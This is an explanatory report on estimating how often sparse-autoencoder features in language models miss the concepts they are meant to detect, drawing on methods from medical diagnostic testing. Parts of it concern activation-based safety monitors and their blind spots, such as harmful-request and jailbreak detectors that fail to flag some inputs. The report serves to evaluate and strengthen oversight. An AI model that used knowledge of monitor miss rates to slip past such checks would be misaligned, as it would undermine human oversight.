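# Estimating the recall of interpretable features in language models without reference labels

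## What recall is and why it is hard to measure

A feature of a language model is a direction or a single unit in the model's internal activity that researchers interpret as detecting a concept, such as a famous bridge, a bug in a program or a request for help with a crime. Its recall is the share of texts containing the concept on which it responds, so a feature with 60% recall misses four in every ten such texts. Researchers can easily check the texts on which a feature responds, but the texts it misses are mixed in with all the others on which it doesn't respond, and usually nobody has labelled those. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they assess a test for a disease that no examination detects without error. They have developed ways around it, which may or may not work for language models.

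Many of the features that researchers study come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, simpler network that they train on a language model's internal activity. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a production model of the AI company Anthropic. An SAE works on one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It takes the vector x that describes the model's activity at that token and computes an activation for every feature:

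activation = max(0, w · x + b)

Training sets the list of weights w and the constant b separately for each feature. A second layer then approximates x by adding up fixed directions, one per feature, each scaled by that feature's activation. Training penalises both the error in this approximation and the activations, and the penalty on activations drives most features to exactly zero on most tokens. The largest of the three SAEs had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token.

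This training uses no predefined concepts. A researcher names a feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly, so a name like "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" is a hypothesis about what the feature detects.

A feature fires on a text when its activation exceeds a stated threshold somewhere in that text. The threshold is usually zero, as in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that can compute recall directly because its data is artificial and the correct labels are known. Some SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and set any activation below it to zero. Mallagundla and Patel (2026) built topic monitors on such SAEs in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*. Raising the threshold usually removes false alarms, but it can add misses and never removes them, so a recall figure means little without its threshold.

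### Hits, misses and the diagnostic test

Suppose that 10,000 texts in a corpus of 1,000,000 contain some concept, such as a harmful request, and that a feature fires on 6,000 of these and on 1,500 of the others. Because the example is invented, we know which texts contain the concept, so a table with four cells can fully describe the feature's performance.

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
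|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 6,000 (hits) | 1,500 (false alarms) | 7,500 |
| Feature silent | 4,000 (misses) | 988,500 (correct silences) | 992,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of concept-containing texts on which the feature fires, here 6,000 out of 10,000, or 60%. The false-negative rate is one minus recall, here 40%. Specificity is the share of concept-free texts on which the feature does not fire, here 988,500 out of 990,000, or about 99.85%. Precision is the share of firings that are correct, here 6,000 out of 7,500, or 80%. Prevalence is the share of all texts that contain the concept, here 1%.

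Overall accuracy is not useful for a concept this rare. The feature classifies 99.45% of the texts correctly, but one that never fired would classify 99% correctly.

Epidemiologists use the same table for diagnostic tests, with patients in place of texts, a disease in place of the concept, and a positive result in place of a firing. They call recall "sensitivity", precision "positive predictive value", and whatever the test is meant to detect the "target condition". To fill in the columns, they need a reference standard, a procedure whose result they treat as the truth. A reference standard that makes no errors is called a gold standard. A biopsy comes close for some tumours, but many other conditions have no procedure that does. For texts, the reference standard would be a careful reader or another language model asked whether the concept is present (an LLM judge). Both make mistakes, and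 usually neither has checked the million texts.

### Why precision is cheap and recall is not

Precision can be estimated from the top row of the table alone, which contains the texts where the feature fires. Suppose a researcher draws 200 of the 7,500 firing texts at random and reads them, which takes an afternoon, or a few minutes with an LLM judge. About 160 will contain the concept, and the estimated precision will be within roughly six percentage points of the true 80% 19 times out of 20.

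Calculating recall requires the left-hand column, which can be identified only from the true labels. The 4,000 misses are scattered among 992,500 silent texts, about one in every 248. If the researcher now reads 200 silent texts and judges them all correctly, the expected number of misses among them is 0.8. There is a 45% chance of finding none, which would put the estimate of recall at 100%. Finding one miss would put it at about 55%, and finding two would put it at 38%. The same amount of reading was enough to estimate precision, but it leaves recall very uncertain.

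Pooling existing labels overstates recall because people mostly label texts that a detector has flagged. Epidemiologists call this verification bias.

Templeton and colleagues encountered this asymmetry in 2024. They set out to show that a concept is reliably present when its feature is active, a property they called specificity. In this report's terms it is precision, because measuring it starts from the feature's activations. For each of four features, they took roughly 1,000 activations and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well the text matched the feature's description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The text matched very well where the feature was strongly active and less well where it was weakly active. For instance, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

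They reported much less on sensitivity, which they found harder to quantify in a scalable and rigorous way. They gave two reasons, one of which was the difficulty of generating text about a concept without bias. For example, someone writing passages about the Golden Gate Bridge will tend to name the bridge. A feature may fire on every such passage but miss one in which a traveller describes only driving north out of the city past the red towers. Recall on the written passages would then be weak evidence of recall on text that people ordinarily produce.

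The other reason was that a feature may represent something narrower than its description. It will then fail to respond to some texts chosen to fit the description, and Templeton and colleagues expected this problem to get worse as features become more abstract. One feature from the same work may be an example. It fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. "Errors in code" is a fair summary, but the researchers had not established that the feature covers all such errors, and they suspected that many other features cover different kinds. The feature's recall for "errors in code" could therefore be poor even if it responds every time to the narrower thing it represents.

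As a basic check, they fed the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature was the most active feature in every language. This is encouraging, though such a sentence is about as easy a case as one could pick. They left further testing to future work, which others have since taken up. For example, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested features on generated texts similar to those that activate them.

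### What depends on it

Tian and colleagues use the example of a feature for harmful requests to explain why recall matters. If the feature activates on all harmful requests, researchers can study it to learn how the model handles harmful input in general. If it activates on only some of them, researchers learn only how the model handles those requests. The activating texts look equally convincing in both cases.

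Low recall does more direct harm in monitoring. Suppose a company used the invented feature to flag conversations for review. Four in five of the flags would be correct, a respectable rate, but the reviewers would have no sign of the 4,000 harmful requests the feature missed.

A single feature may not be reliable enough for this job. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to detect harmful intent in user prompts, including jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's safeguards. A detector built on a single SAE feature did badly and could not even fit its training examples. A detector with about 20 features fitted those examples but did distinctly worse on new kinds of prompt. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity with labelled examples, was nearly perfect on both the training examples and the new kinds of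 prompt. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used a model's own neurons as detectors, with no further training. The neurons generally beat keyword search at finding harmful text but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Mallagundla and Patel cite a more favourable result, in which probes on SAE features detected personal data in production at the Japanese company Rakuten and carried over to real traffic better than other probes. Still, a researcher who has good labels will often do better to train a probe, and can then also compute its recall on held-out examples. Features are most attractive when labels are missing, which is also when recall is hardest to measure. A probe's recall on unlabelled live traffic is as uncertain as any feature's.

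Interest in monitors that read a model's internal activity has grown. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain neural networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. By December 2026 it had moved much of its effort to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitoring only their outputs and written reasoning may catch less. Lindsey concludes that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that inspect activations directly has become more urgent. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. The rate of missed cases is one of the first things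 users of any such monitor would want to know, whether or not it uses SAE features.

### The recall identity

Precision and recall share a cell of the table, the 6,000 hits, and this gives a way from one to the other. Write C for "the text contains the concept" and F for "the feature fires". Recall is the probability of F given C, and by the definition of conditional probability

P(F given C) = P(C and F) ÷ P(C).

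The same definition, applied the other way round, gives

P(C and F) = P(C given F) × P(F).

The first factor on the right is precision and the second is the firing rate, the share of all texts on which the feature fires. P(C) is prevalence. Substituting the second line into the first gives

**recall = precision × firing rate ÷ prevalence.**

In the invented corpus the firing rate is 7,500 in 1,000,000, or 0.75%, and so recall is 0.80 × 0.0075 ÷ 0.01 = 0.60.

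In this form of Bayes' theorem, prevalence is the hard term to estimate. A computer can find the firing rate by running the model over the corpus and counting, and a person can estimate precision by reading a few hundred passages where the feature fires. But the feature's activations don't directly show how common the concept is in the corpus.

All three terms have to come from the same corpus, with the same threshold and the same definition of the concept. If the researcher checks only the strongest activations, finds the concept in every one, and enters a precision of 100%, the estimated recall is 75% when the true recall is 60%. Precision from another corpus can be further off. If the feature's recall and specificity stayed the same but the concept appeared in one text in 1,000 rather than one in 100, the feature would produce 600 hits and about 1,514 false alarms per million texts, and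 its precision would fall from 80% to about 28%. Precision measured on a test set with many harmful requests therefore cannot be used to estimate recall on ordinary traffic, where such requests are rarer.

With precision and the firing rate fixed at their true values, recall depends only on prevalence. Hits make up 0.6% of the corpus, so prevalence must be at least 0.6%, and if it were exactly that, recall would be 100%. Recall would be 75% at a prevalence of 0.8%, is 60% at the true prevalence of 1%, and would be 30% at 2%. Overestimating prevalence by one percentage point therefore halves the estimated recall.

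The researcher can also leave prevalence aside and estimate the number of misses:

recall = hits ÷ (hits + misses).

Multiplying precision by the number of firings gives the hits, 0.80 × 7,500 = 6,000, and with 4,000 misses recall is again 60%. Both routes require an estimate of how many of the 992,500 texts where the feature did not fire contain the concept, because the texts that contain the concept are the hits plus the misses.

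## Deciding what counts as a miss

A feature misses something when it stays inactive on text that contains what it should detect. Researchers use at least three criteria for whether the text contains it: a person reading the text would say the concept is there, the model represents the concept internally while processing the text, or the text resembles other texts on which the feature fires. In medical testing, these would be called three target conditions, and the same feature can have a different recall for each.

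The traveller who never names the Golden Gate Bridge might write in a diary, "We drove north out of the city, under the red towers, and came out of the fog in Marin." A reader who knows San Francisco would say that this is about the bridge, and by that standard a bridge feature that does not fire has missed it. But a small language model may process the line without any internal activity that represents the bridge, in which case the feature had nothing to detect. A larger model probably does have that activity. If nearly every text on which the feature fires contains the bridge's name, the diary line does not resemble those texts, so a test based on resemblance would not count the feature's failure to fire as a miss.

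What counts as a miss depends on how the recall estimate will be used. A company that screens conversations needs to know what they contain, whether or not its model represents it. Someone studying how the model works cares more about what the model represents, and usually tests for it with a linear probe. But a successful probe shows only that a classifier can extract the information from the model's activations, not that the model uses it.

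Resemblance is the easiest target to test, and Tian and colleagues tested something close to it with their generated texts. But the feature itself determines the test, so a feature that fires only on the bridge's name could score 100%. Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, insist that the standard for a medical test must be independent of the test, and resemblance fails that requirement. It measures a feature's consistency, which is useful to know, but not its recall for a concept.

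The word "monosemantic", which researchers use for a unit with a single meaning, is ambiguous in the same way. According to *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, they use it to mean that the unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a concept, or plays one causal role in the model's computation. A unit can meet one of these definitions but not another.

### Tokens, thresholds and corpora

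Even with the target fixed, recall depends on whether the researcher counts tokens or passages. Suppose a passage names the bridge three times and the feature fires once. That is one hit and two misses if the researcher counts tokens, but a single hit if they count passages. Counting passages therefore tends to give higher recall, but it also raises the false-alarm rate. If errors are independent, a feature that fires wrongly on one token in 10,000 will do so at least once in about 9.5% of 1,000-token passages, so its specificity falls from 99.99% per token to about 90.5% per passage.

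In the Top-K SAE, a common design, the threshold for firing varies from token to token. The SAE keeps only the K highest-scoring features on each token and sets the rest to zero. A feature can therefore have the same score on two tokens but fire on only one of them, because more features score higher than it on the other.

Recall depends on the corpus because some instances of a concept are harder to detect than others. A feature that responds to harmful requests in English but rarely in other languages will have higher recall on English conversations than on worldwide traffic, so reports of recall should state both the corpus and the threshold.

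### Feature absorption

Some misses result from how researchers train SAEs. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a general feature often doesn't fire where a more specific one does, which they called feature absorption. It occurs when one concept always comes with another, as the word "short" always comes with "starts with S".

Let p and c be orthogonal unit vectors in the model's activity, where p represents "starts with S" and c represents "short". Ignoring everything else, the activity is p on the token "sun" and p + c on "short". If an SAE had one feature for each direction, both would fire on "short" with an activation of 1 each. Together they would reconstruct p + c exactly, with a total activation of 2.

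The "short" feature could instead have the combined direction (p + c) ÷ √2, which also has length one. With an activation of √2, or about 1.41, it would rebuild p + c on its own. The error would still be zero, but the penalty on activations would fall from 2 to 1.41. This works only if the "starts with S" feature doesn't activate on "short". Training can achieve that by setting that feature's weights to p − c, so that its score is 1 on "sun" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". Training therefore favours this second solution, in which the general feature misses "short" and has lower recall.

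Chanin and colleagues produced the effect in a small simulation with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made concept 1, present in 5% of the inputs, occur only alongside concept 0, present in 25%. The feature for concept 0 stopped firing whenever concept 1 was present. Concept 1 was present in a fifth of the inputs containing concept 0, so the feature's recall was 80%. Its precision was still 100%, so checking only the inputs on which it fired would not have revealed the problem.

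### The first-letter experiments

To look for absorption in real models, the researchers needed a concept whose labels were easy to get and certain to be correct, so they chose the first letter of a token. Most of their tests used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and the SAEs that Google DeepMind had published for it. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and found the SAE feature that best matched it.

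No SAE did as well as the probes. The letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs where few features fired per token, and low precision and high recall where many fired. One feature looked like a good detector of "starts with S", with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.81. Yet it did not fire on "short", which the probe classified correctly and the model could spell.

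A feature for "short" and its variants fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's as the main feature's was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Setting it to zero reduced the model's preference for S over the other letters far more than setting any other feature to zero. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model was using the "starts with S" information even though the main feature did not fire.

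Chanin and colleagues counted a token as absorbed if the probe classified it correctly, none of the main features for the letter fired, and one other feature, at least slightly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in larger SAEs and in those where fewer features fire at once. Their count is probably too low because it leaves out tokens where absorption is spread across several features or the main feature fires weakly. The method also fails beyond layer 17 of the model, because by then the information about the letter has moved to a different token.

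### Misses that absorption does not explain

Later work on the same task suggests that absorption does not explain most misses. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, examined 36 other SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on about 169,000 tokens. For each letter, they took the narrowest feature that fired on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. In one SAE, the feature for "s" had a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.76. The selection rule almost guarantees a recall of at least about 0.7, so the 0.77 is weak evidence about SAE features in general, and the misses are more informative.

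This feature missed 682 test tokens that begin with s. Other features had absorbed 486 of them, and one feature alone absorbed 306. That feature responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens on which it fires begin with s. So, unlike "short", it is not a special case of "starts with s". Where the two features overlap, the SAE uses the more specific one. Of the 7,067 absorbing features in these SAEs, none fired only on tokens covered by the general feature it replaced.

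Absorption explained an unusually large share of the misses for the "s" feature. Across all the SAEs, only 19% of the tokens that a letter's feature missed were absorbed. Some SAEs, in which very few features fire at once, had no feature for the letter. In other cases the model itself encodes the letter weakly. For example, letter features often missed Indonesian verbs beginning with ber- or me-, and even among the 327 missed verbs that the probe classified correctly, other features had absorbed only 7. A purely English corpus would leave these verbs out. A reader would clearly count them as misses, but that is debatable if the target is what the model represents.

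In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) use the absorption rate to check whether features still fire where they should after pruning removes some of a model's weights. But a low absorption rate is weak evidence of high recall if four in five misses have a cause other than absorption, as on the first-letter task.

Sometimes the feature's name is wrong. In 55% of SAE-letter pairs, the feature that Zhang and colleagues selected fired on nearly all of the letter's tokens (median recall 0.97), but on 2.7 times as many tokens in total. Many of the extra tokens had the letter in second place, so "the letter near the start" is a better name, and recall for that concept is different. Even so, no simple description fitted well. Rules written by a language model scored better on a sample with equal numbers of tokens from each group than on the whole vocabulary, because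 a balanced sample doesn't penalise a description for being too broad.

Renaming a feature is legitimate, but a researcher who does it after seeing the misses can raise recall without changing the feature. Researchers therefore have to define the feature before they look at the misses, and test any new definition on fresh texts.

All these results concern the spelling of single tokens, where the labels are certain. Nobody can infer from them how often absorption is the reason a harmful-request feature fails to fire.

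### One feature or a group

Whether a miss should count when another feature covers it depends on the purpose of the evaluation. It should count for a monitor built on one feature, since the monitor raises no flag. It arguably shouldn't count for a researcher who wants to know whether the SAE captures the concept at all, but the researcher is then testing a group of features and needs to score them together. Chanin and colleagues found a harmless case in which one feature fired on tokens beginning with a lowercase l and another on tokens beginning with a capital L. Each has poor recall for "starts with L", but their combined recall is clearly better.

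Adding the "st" feature to the "s" feature would raise recall from 77% to at least 87%, and adding every absorbing feature would raise it to at least 93%. But 44% of the tokens on which the "st" feature fires don't begin with s, and these would become new false alarms unless the "s" feature already fires on them.

The invented corpus shows both effects. Suppose a second feature, for requests about malware, fires on 3,000 of the 10,000 harmful requests, including 2,500 that the original feature missed. It also fires on 2,000 harmless texts, including 200 on which the original feature had already fired.

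| Rule | Hits | False alarms | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feature alone | 6,000 | 1,500 | 60% | 99.85% | 80% |
| Malware feature alone | 3,000 | 2,000 | 30% | 99.80% | 60% |
| Either fires | 8,500 | 3,300 | 85% | 99.67% | 72% |
| Both fire | 500 | 200 | 5% | 99.98% | 71% |

Under the "either" rule, adding a feature can only increase recall and reduce specificity, or leave them unchanged. The "both" rule has the opposite effect. Requiring several features to fire together can still help when each is too broad on its own. Zhang and colleagues, using sentences from Yelp reviews, raised the F1 score for one-star reviews from 0.541 to 0.590 by requiring three features to fire together instead of relying on one.

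The "either" rule can be abused, because a large enough group will fire on almost everything and reach a recall near 100%. Choosing the group is also difficult. In one large SAE, Zhang and colleagues found about 79 absorbing features per letter, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens. They could find these features because they knew every token's first letter. Without labels, a researcher has to guess which features belong in the group. One who picks them using a few labelled texts needs other texts to score them, and the group may still do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text, as Smith and colleagues' detector of about 20 features did on new kinds of prompt.

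### When nobody has defined the target

So far the concept itself has been clear. Latent class analysis infers each test's error rates from how several tests agree. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, repeat the objection that a test's accuracy at detecting a disease isn't well defined if no one has defined the disease. Alonzo and Pepe describe infection in such an analysis as merely the intangible that links the test results. The same objection applies to features. If a feature and several LLM judges largely agree about a set of texts, they may be agreeing on "harmful request" or on "mentions a weapon", and we can't tell from the agreement alone which concept the estimated recall is for.

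One reply is to define the target by an explicit rule. Alonzo and Pepe did this with 324 patients tested for chlamydia, a bacterial infection. Laboratory culture rarely gives a false positive but misses some infections. If a positive culture defines infection, 23 patients were infected and the test under evaluation detected 20 of them, a sensitivity of 87%. If a positive result on either culture or a DNA test defines infection, 29 were infected and the test detected 24, a sensitivity of 83%. Both figures are well defined, and neither definition depends on the test under evaluation. But an explicit rule can still be a poor one, and few people would accept "contains a word from this list" as the definition of a harmful request.

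When no rule can settle who has a condition, medical researchers often ask a panel of experts. *Bladder pain syndrome*, the protocol for a study of women with chronic pelvic pain, uses a panel because there are no agreed rules for the condition. In *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of tests for a disorder of the middle ear, six specialists worked in two panels. They saw each patient's history and examination but, with one exception, not the results of the tests under evaluation. Both panels judged the same 20 patients so that the researchers could measure their agreement. A panel could judge texts in the same way, without being told where the feature fired. However, the panel's working methods then become part of the definition of a miss. Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues (2025), in *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, found that medical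 studies often leave out key details of these methods, which makes their results hard to reproduce.

A panel also helps to distinguish labels that are hard to obtain from labels that no judge could settle. *Toward an operative diagnosis in sepsis* similarly distinguishes conditions that are difficult or costly to diagnose from those, like sepsis, that have no real gold standard. An expert may need a day to establish whether a program contains a particular bug, but there is an answer. There may be no answer to whether a request for the history of nerve agents is harmful, even for readers who know everything about the case. Giving the judges more time, more context and a chance to discuss can show which kind of label is involved. If their disagreements mostly disappear, the labels were only hard to obtain. If the disagreements persist, the definition is too loose, and collecting more labels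 won't fix it.

Suppose that a strict reading of "harmful request" covers 8,000 texts in the invented corpus, and the feature fires on 5,600 of them. A broad reading covers 15,000, and the feature fires on 6,600. Moving from the strict reading to the broad one lowers recall from 70% to 44% and raises precision from 75% to 88%. Labelling all million texts wouldn't narrow the gap in recall, because it comes from the definition and not from sampling error. The researcher can tighten the definition or report recall under both readings, but an average of the two figures wouldn't describe recall under either reading.

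If no definition is acceptable, it may be better not to estimate recall. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation of diagnostic tests when there is no gold standard*, suggest that medical researchers in this position validate a test by means other than its accuracy, though they add that such methods need more development. For a feature, one could check whether switching it off changes how often the model refuses requests. That would give evidence about what the feature does, but not a miss rate.

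## How feature recall has been measured so far

Most researchers who have tried to measure recall have used easily obtained texts on which a feature should fire, and counted how often it does. They have found such texts with simple rules, asked language models to write them, translated them, or used artificial data instead of text. Few have labelled a corpus by hand. The results range from nearly 100% to below 50%, partly because not all of them measure recall.

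### Rules computed from characters

In 2023 the easiest way to measure recall without labels was to choose concepts that a short program can recognise. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer language model and closely examined a few features, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. Arabic script has its own range of character codes, so a program can score each token by how much more likely it is to appear in Arabic-script text than in text generally.

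Arabic-script tokens made up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. They made up 25% of the tokens where the feature was barely active and 98% of those where it was strongly active. The 81%, 25% and 98% figures all measure precision. The reported evidence of sensitivity was a correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activity and the rule, over 40 million tokens.

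A correlation mixes precision and recall. For two yes-or-no signals that are both rare, it is approximately

correlation ≈ √(precision × recall).

The feature in the invented corpus, with 80% precision and 60% recall, would have a correlation of about 0.69 with the truth, as would a feature with 60% precision and 80% recall. If the Arabic feature were simply on or off, a correlation of 0.74 and a precision of 0.81 would imply a recall of 0.74² ÷ 0.81, or about 68%. But its activation varies in strength, which can raise or lower the correlation, so 68% is only a rough guess.

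In a random sample of text, the feature did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", and a different Arabic-script feature fired in exactly those places. Where the model split one Arabic character into several tokens, the feature fired only on the last token, while another feature fired on the first. These count as misses when this feature is scored alone, but most would disappear if the Arabic-script features were scored as a group.

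The rule can also miss examples that the feature catches. The DNA rule missed sequences that contained spaces, punctuation or missing letters, and the DNA feature caught more of them. When the rule supplies the labels, those correct firings count as false positives, and the estimated recall covers only sequences that the rule matches.

Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that they picked these features because they were easy to analyse, and that a rule for something like text about fantasy games would be hard to write. The first-letter experiments that revealed absorption used the same approach, with spelling as the rule, but nobody has such a rule for harmful requests.

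### Texts written to resemble the feature's examples

Tian and colleagues did without a rule by having a language model write the test texts. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model over 2 million tokens of ordinary text and collect 15 snippets on which the feature fires. Ten are the strongest activations, and the other five are a random draw that favours stronger ones. Each snippet keeps only ten tokens on either side of the token that activated the feature.
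2. Show the 15 snippets to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, with the activating tokens marked, and ask it for ten new texts like them.
3. Run the new texts through the model and the SAE.
4. Calculate the share of new texts on which the feature fires, which is its sensitivity score.

The prompt contains no description of the feature. In early trials, adding an automatically written description made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the descriptions were often too general. Resemblance to the 15 snippets therefore replaces a gold standard.

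To be tested, a feature had to fire often enough to supply 15 snippets, and on at least 90% of its own snippets after they were shortened. These requirements excluded 51% of features in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 79% in SAEs with about a million. The 90% requirement is reasonable because a feature that doesn't fire on its own shortened examples probably won't fire on imitations of them either, and this would be little evidence about its sensitivity. But the requirement also removes features that depend on longer context, which could easily include a feature for harmful intent. In a separate collection of 112 smaller SAEs, the 90% requirement raised the mean score from 0.83 to 0.98.

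Among the features that remained, mean sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in the SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Wider SAEs also had lower sensitivity in all seven SAE designs compared, and the trend remained after an adjustment for how often features fire. The true decline may be steeper, because the filter removed more features from the wider SAEs. At a given width, sensitivity was slightly higher in SAEs where more features were active at once.

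A feature can have a high interpretability score but low sensitivity. In one SAE with a million features, 1,347 of the tested features had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning that a language model could use a description of the feature to predict very well where it would fire. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Sensitivity was measured on only ten texts per feature, so a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or lower about 15% of the time. But a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.9 would score that low only about once in 600 tries, so chance could account for only two or three of the 82 being features that sensitive.

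A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations. To check this, Tian and colleagues asked people to compare single texts with a feature's activating snippets, without telling them where each text came from. The annotators rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the snippets, compared with 83% of 24 texts that had activated it. They rated all 16 texts written for unrelated features as weakly related or unrelated. With groups this small, the four-point difference has a margin of error of about 18 points, but the failures were clearly not just bad imitations. The check covered only features with high interpretability scores, and it couldn't test the kinds of text that GPT-4.1-mini never wrote.

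### Paraphrases

Another way to get test texts is to paraphrase the ones on which the feature fires. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, did this for Top-K SAEs, which keep only the K highest-scoring features. They defined sensitivity as the probability that a feature active on a text is still active on a paraphrase of it.

In SAEs trained on GPT-2, a small, old OpenAI model, common features nearly always stayed active after the rewording, with scores of 0.96 or more. Rare features, defined here as those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, scored 0.65 in the smallest SAE and 0.585 in the largest. On a bigger set of new texts, the largest SAE scored 0.467 for rare features, so changing the texts alone lowered the score by about 0.12.

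These results conflict with Tian and colleagues' findings on what lowers sensitivity. When Huang and colleagues varied the number of features and K separately, the number of features made almost no difference, but raising K from 32 to 128 reduced the mean score for rare features from 0.645 to 0.497. Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in wider SAEs and slightly higher sensitivity where more features were active.

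The two groups measured different things, which may explain the conflict. Huang and colleagues averaged the model's activity over all the tokens in a text and gave the SAE that average, although they had trained it on single tokens. A feature that normally responds to one word may behave differently on an average over 60 tokens. Their scores are therefore weak evidence about how often a monitor that reads every token would miss a paraphrased request.

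### Artificial data with known features

*SynthSAEBench* has perfect labels because it generates synthetic model activations instead of using text, so the active concepts are known. It represents concepts as 16,384 random directions, turns each one on with a chosen probability, and adds up the active ones to produce an activation. Some directions tend to occur together, and some occur only when a more general one is present, so absorption can arise. *SynthSAEBench* then trains SAEs with 4,096 features on this data, pairs each feature with the direction it most resembles, and treats the feature as a detector of that direction.

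Recall rose and precision fell as the researchers let more features be active at once. The best design reached a mean F1 score of about 0.88. Because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, this sets a lower limit on recall:

recall ≥ F1 ÷ (2 − F1) = 0.88 ÷ 1.12 ≈ 0.79.

Mean recall in that SAE was therefore at least 79%, and higher if precision was below 100%. Linear probes trained with the correct labels on the 4,096 most frequent directions had a mean recall of 96.8% and a mean precision of 98.0%. Almost all the information needed to detect the directions was available, so most of the SAEs' errors came from the SAEs themselves.

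The average also makes the SAEs look better than they are, because it excludes directions that have no feature paired with them. With 4,096 features for 16,384 directions, there are at least 12,288 of these. A researcher looking for a concept represented by one of them would find no feature dedicated to it.

This result does not justify expecting a recall of 79% from a harmful-request feature. The benchmark assumes that every concept is a direction in the model's activations, which may not be true of all concepts. It also relies on guesses about how many concepts a real model has and how closely they are related. Artificial data is more useful for testing a method of estimating recall, because the estimate can be compared with the true recall.

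### Scores based on written explanations

Most people who use a feature rely on a short explanation of it, often written by a language model from the examples that activate the feature most strongly. Many published scores measure how well the explanation matches the places where the feature fires. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 such scores. The paper treats the explanation as a prediction of the feature's activity, so what it calls "recall" is the feature's precision as a detector, and what it calls "precision" is the feature's recall. Below, both terms describe the feature as a detector.

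In one example, a neuron fires on the first three of six pictures, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 100% | 67% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 50% | 100% |

If the correct explanation of a feature is "pet", recall is just as high for "dog", and precision is just as high for "animal". Scoring by recall alone therefore rewards explanations that are too narrow, and scoring by precision alone rewards ones that are too broad.

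Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether scores such as recall and precision fall, as they should, when a concept's labels are made less accurate. They first deleted a random half of the correct labels, and recall fell noticeably in only 46% of cases. They then doubled the number of positive labels by adding wrong ones, and precision never fell. The F1 score and ordinary correlation passed both tests.

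A recall figure should be reported with the precision for the same explanation. This is difficult with generated texts, because a text written to contain the concept has a positive label but the other texts have no reliable labels. Researchers who use only generated texts are therefore largely limited to scores that favour narrow explanations.

Correlation failed the second test when half the sample came from the strongest activations and half from random inputs, a common way to reduce labelling. Such a sample is poor evidence about recall because it rarely includes a miss, meaning a text where the concept is present but the feature is inactive. In the invented corpus, a sample of 25 strongly activating texts and 25 random ones would contain 0.1 misses on average in its random half. In nearly every such sample, the feature would be correctly active or correctly inactive on every text, whether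 its recall is 60% or 95%.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether features still fire when the meaning stays the same but the language or script changes. The study used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one to the other without loss, so the two versions differ only in their letters. Karne chose features of Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, that fired on both the English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it and whose labels described content, such as "political leaders". The study counted a miss when such a feature did not fire on another version of the sentence.

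| Version of the sentence | Miss rate, earliest layer tested | Miss rate, deepest layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

The comparison between the two scripts is the most convincing part of the study. At the deepest layer, changing only the alphabet raised the miss rate by nine points, and nothing in the features' labels indicated that it would. Karne suggests this is because models are trained on little Serbian Cyrillic. That explanation fits the order of the results, but the study didn't test it directly.

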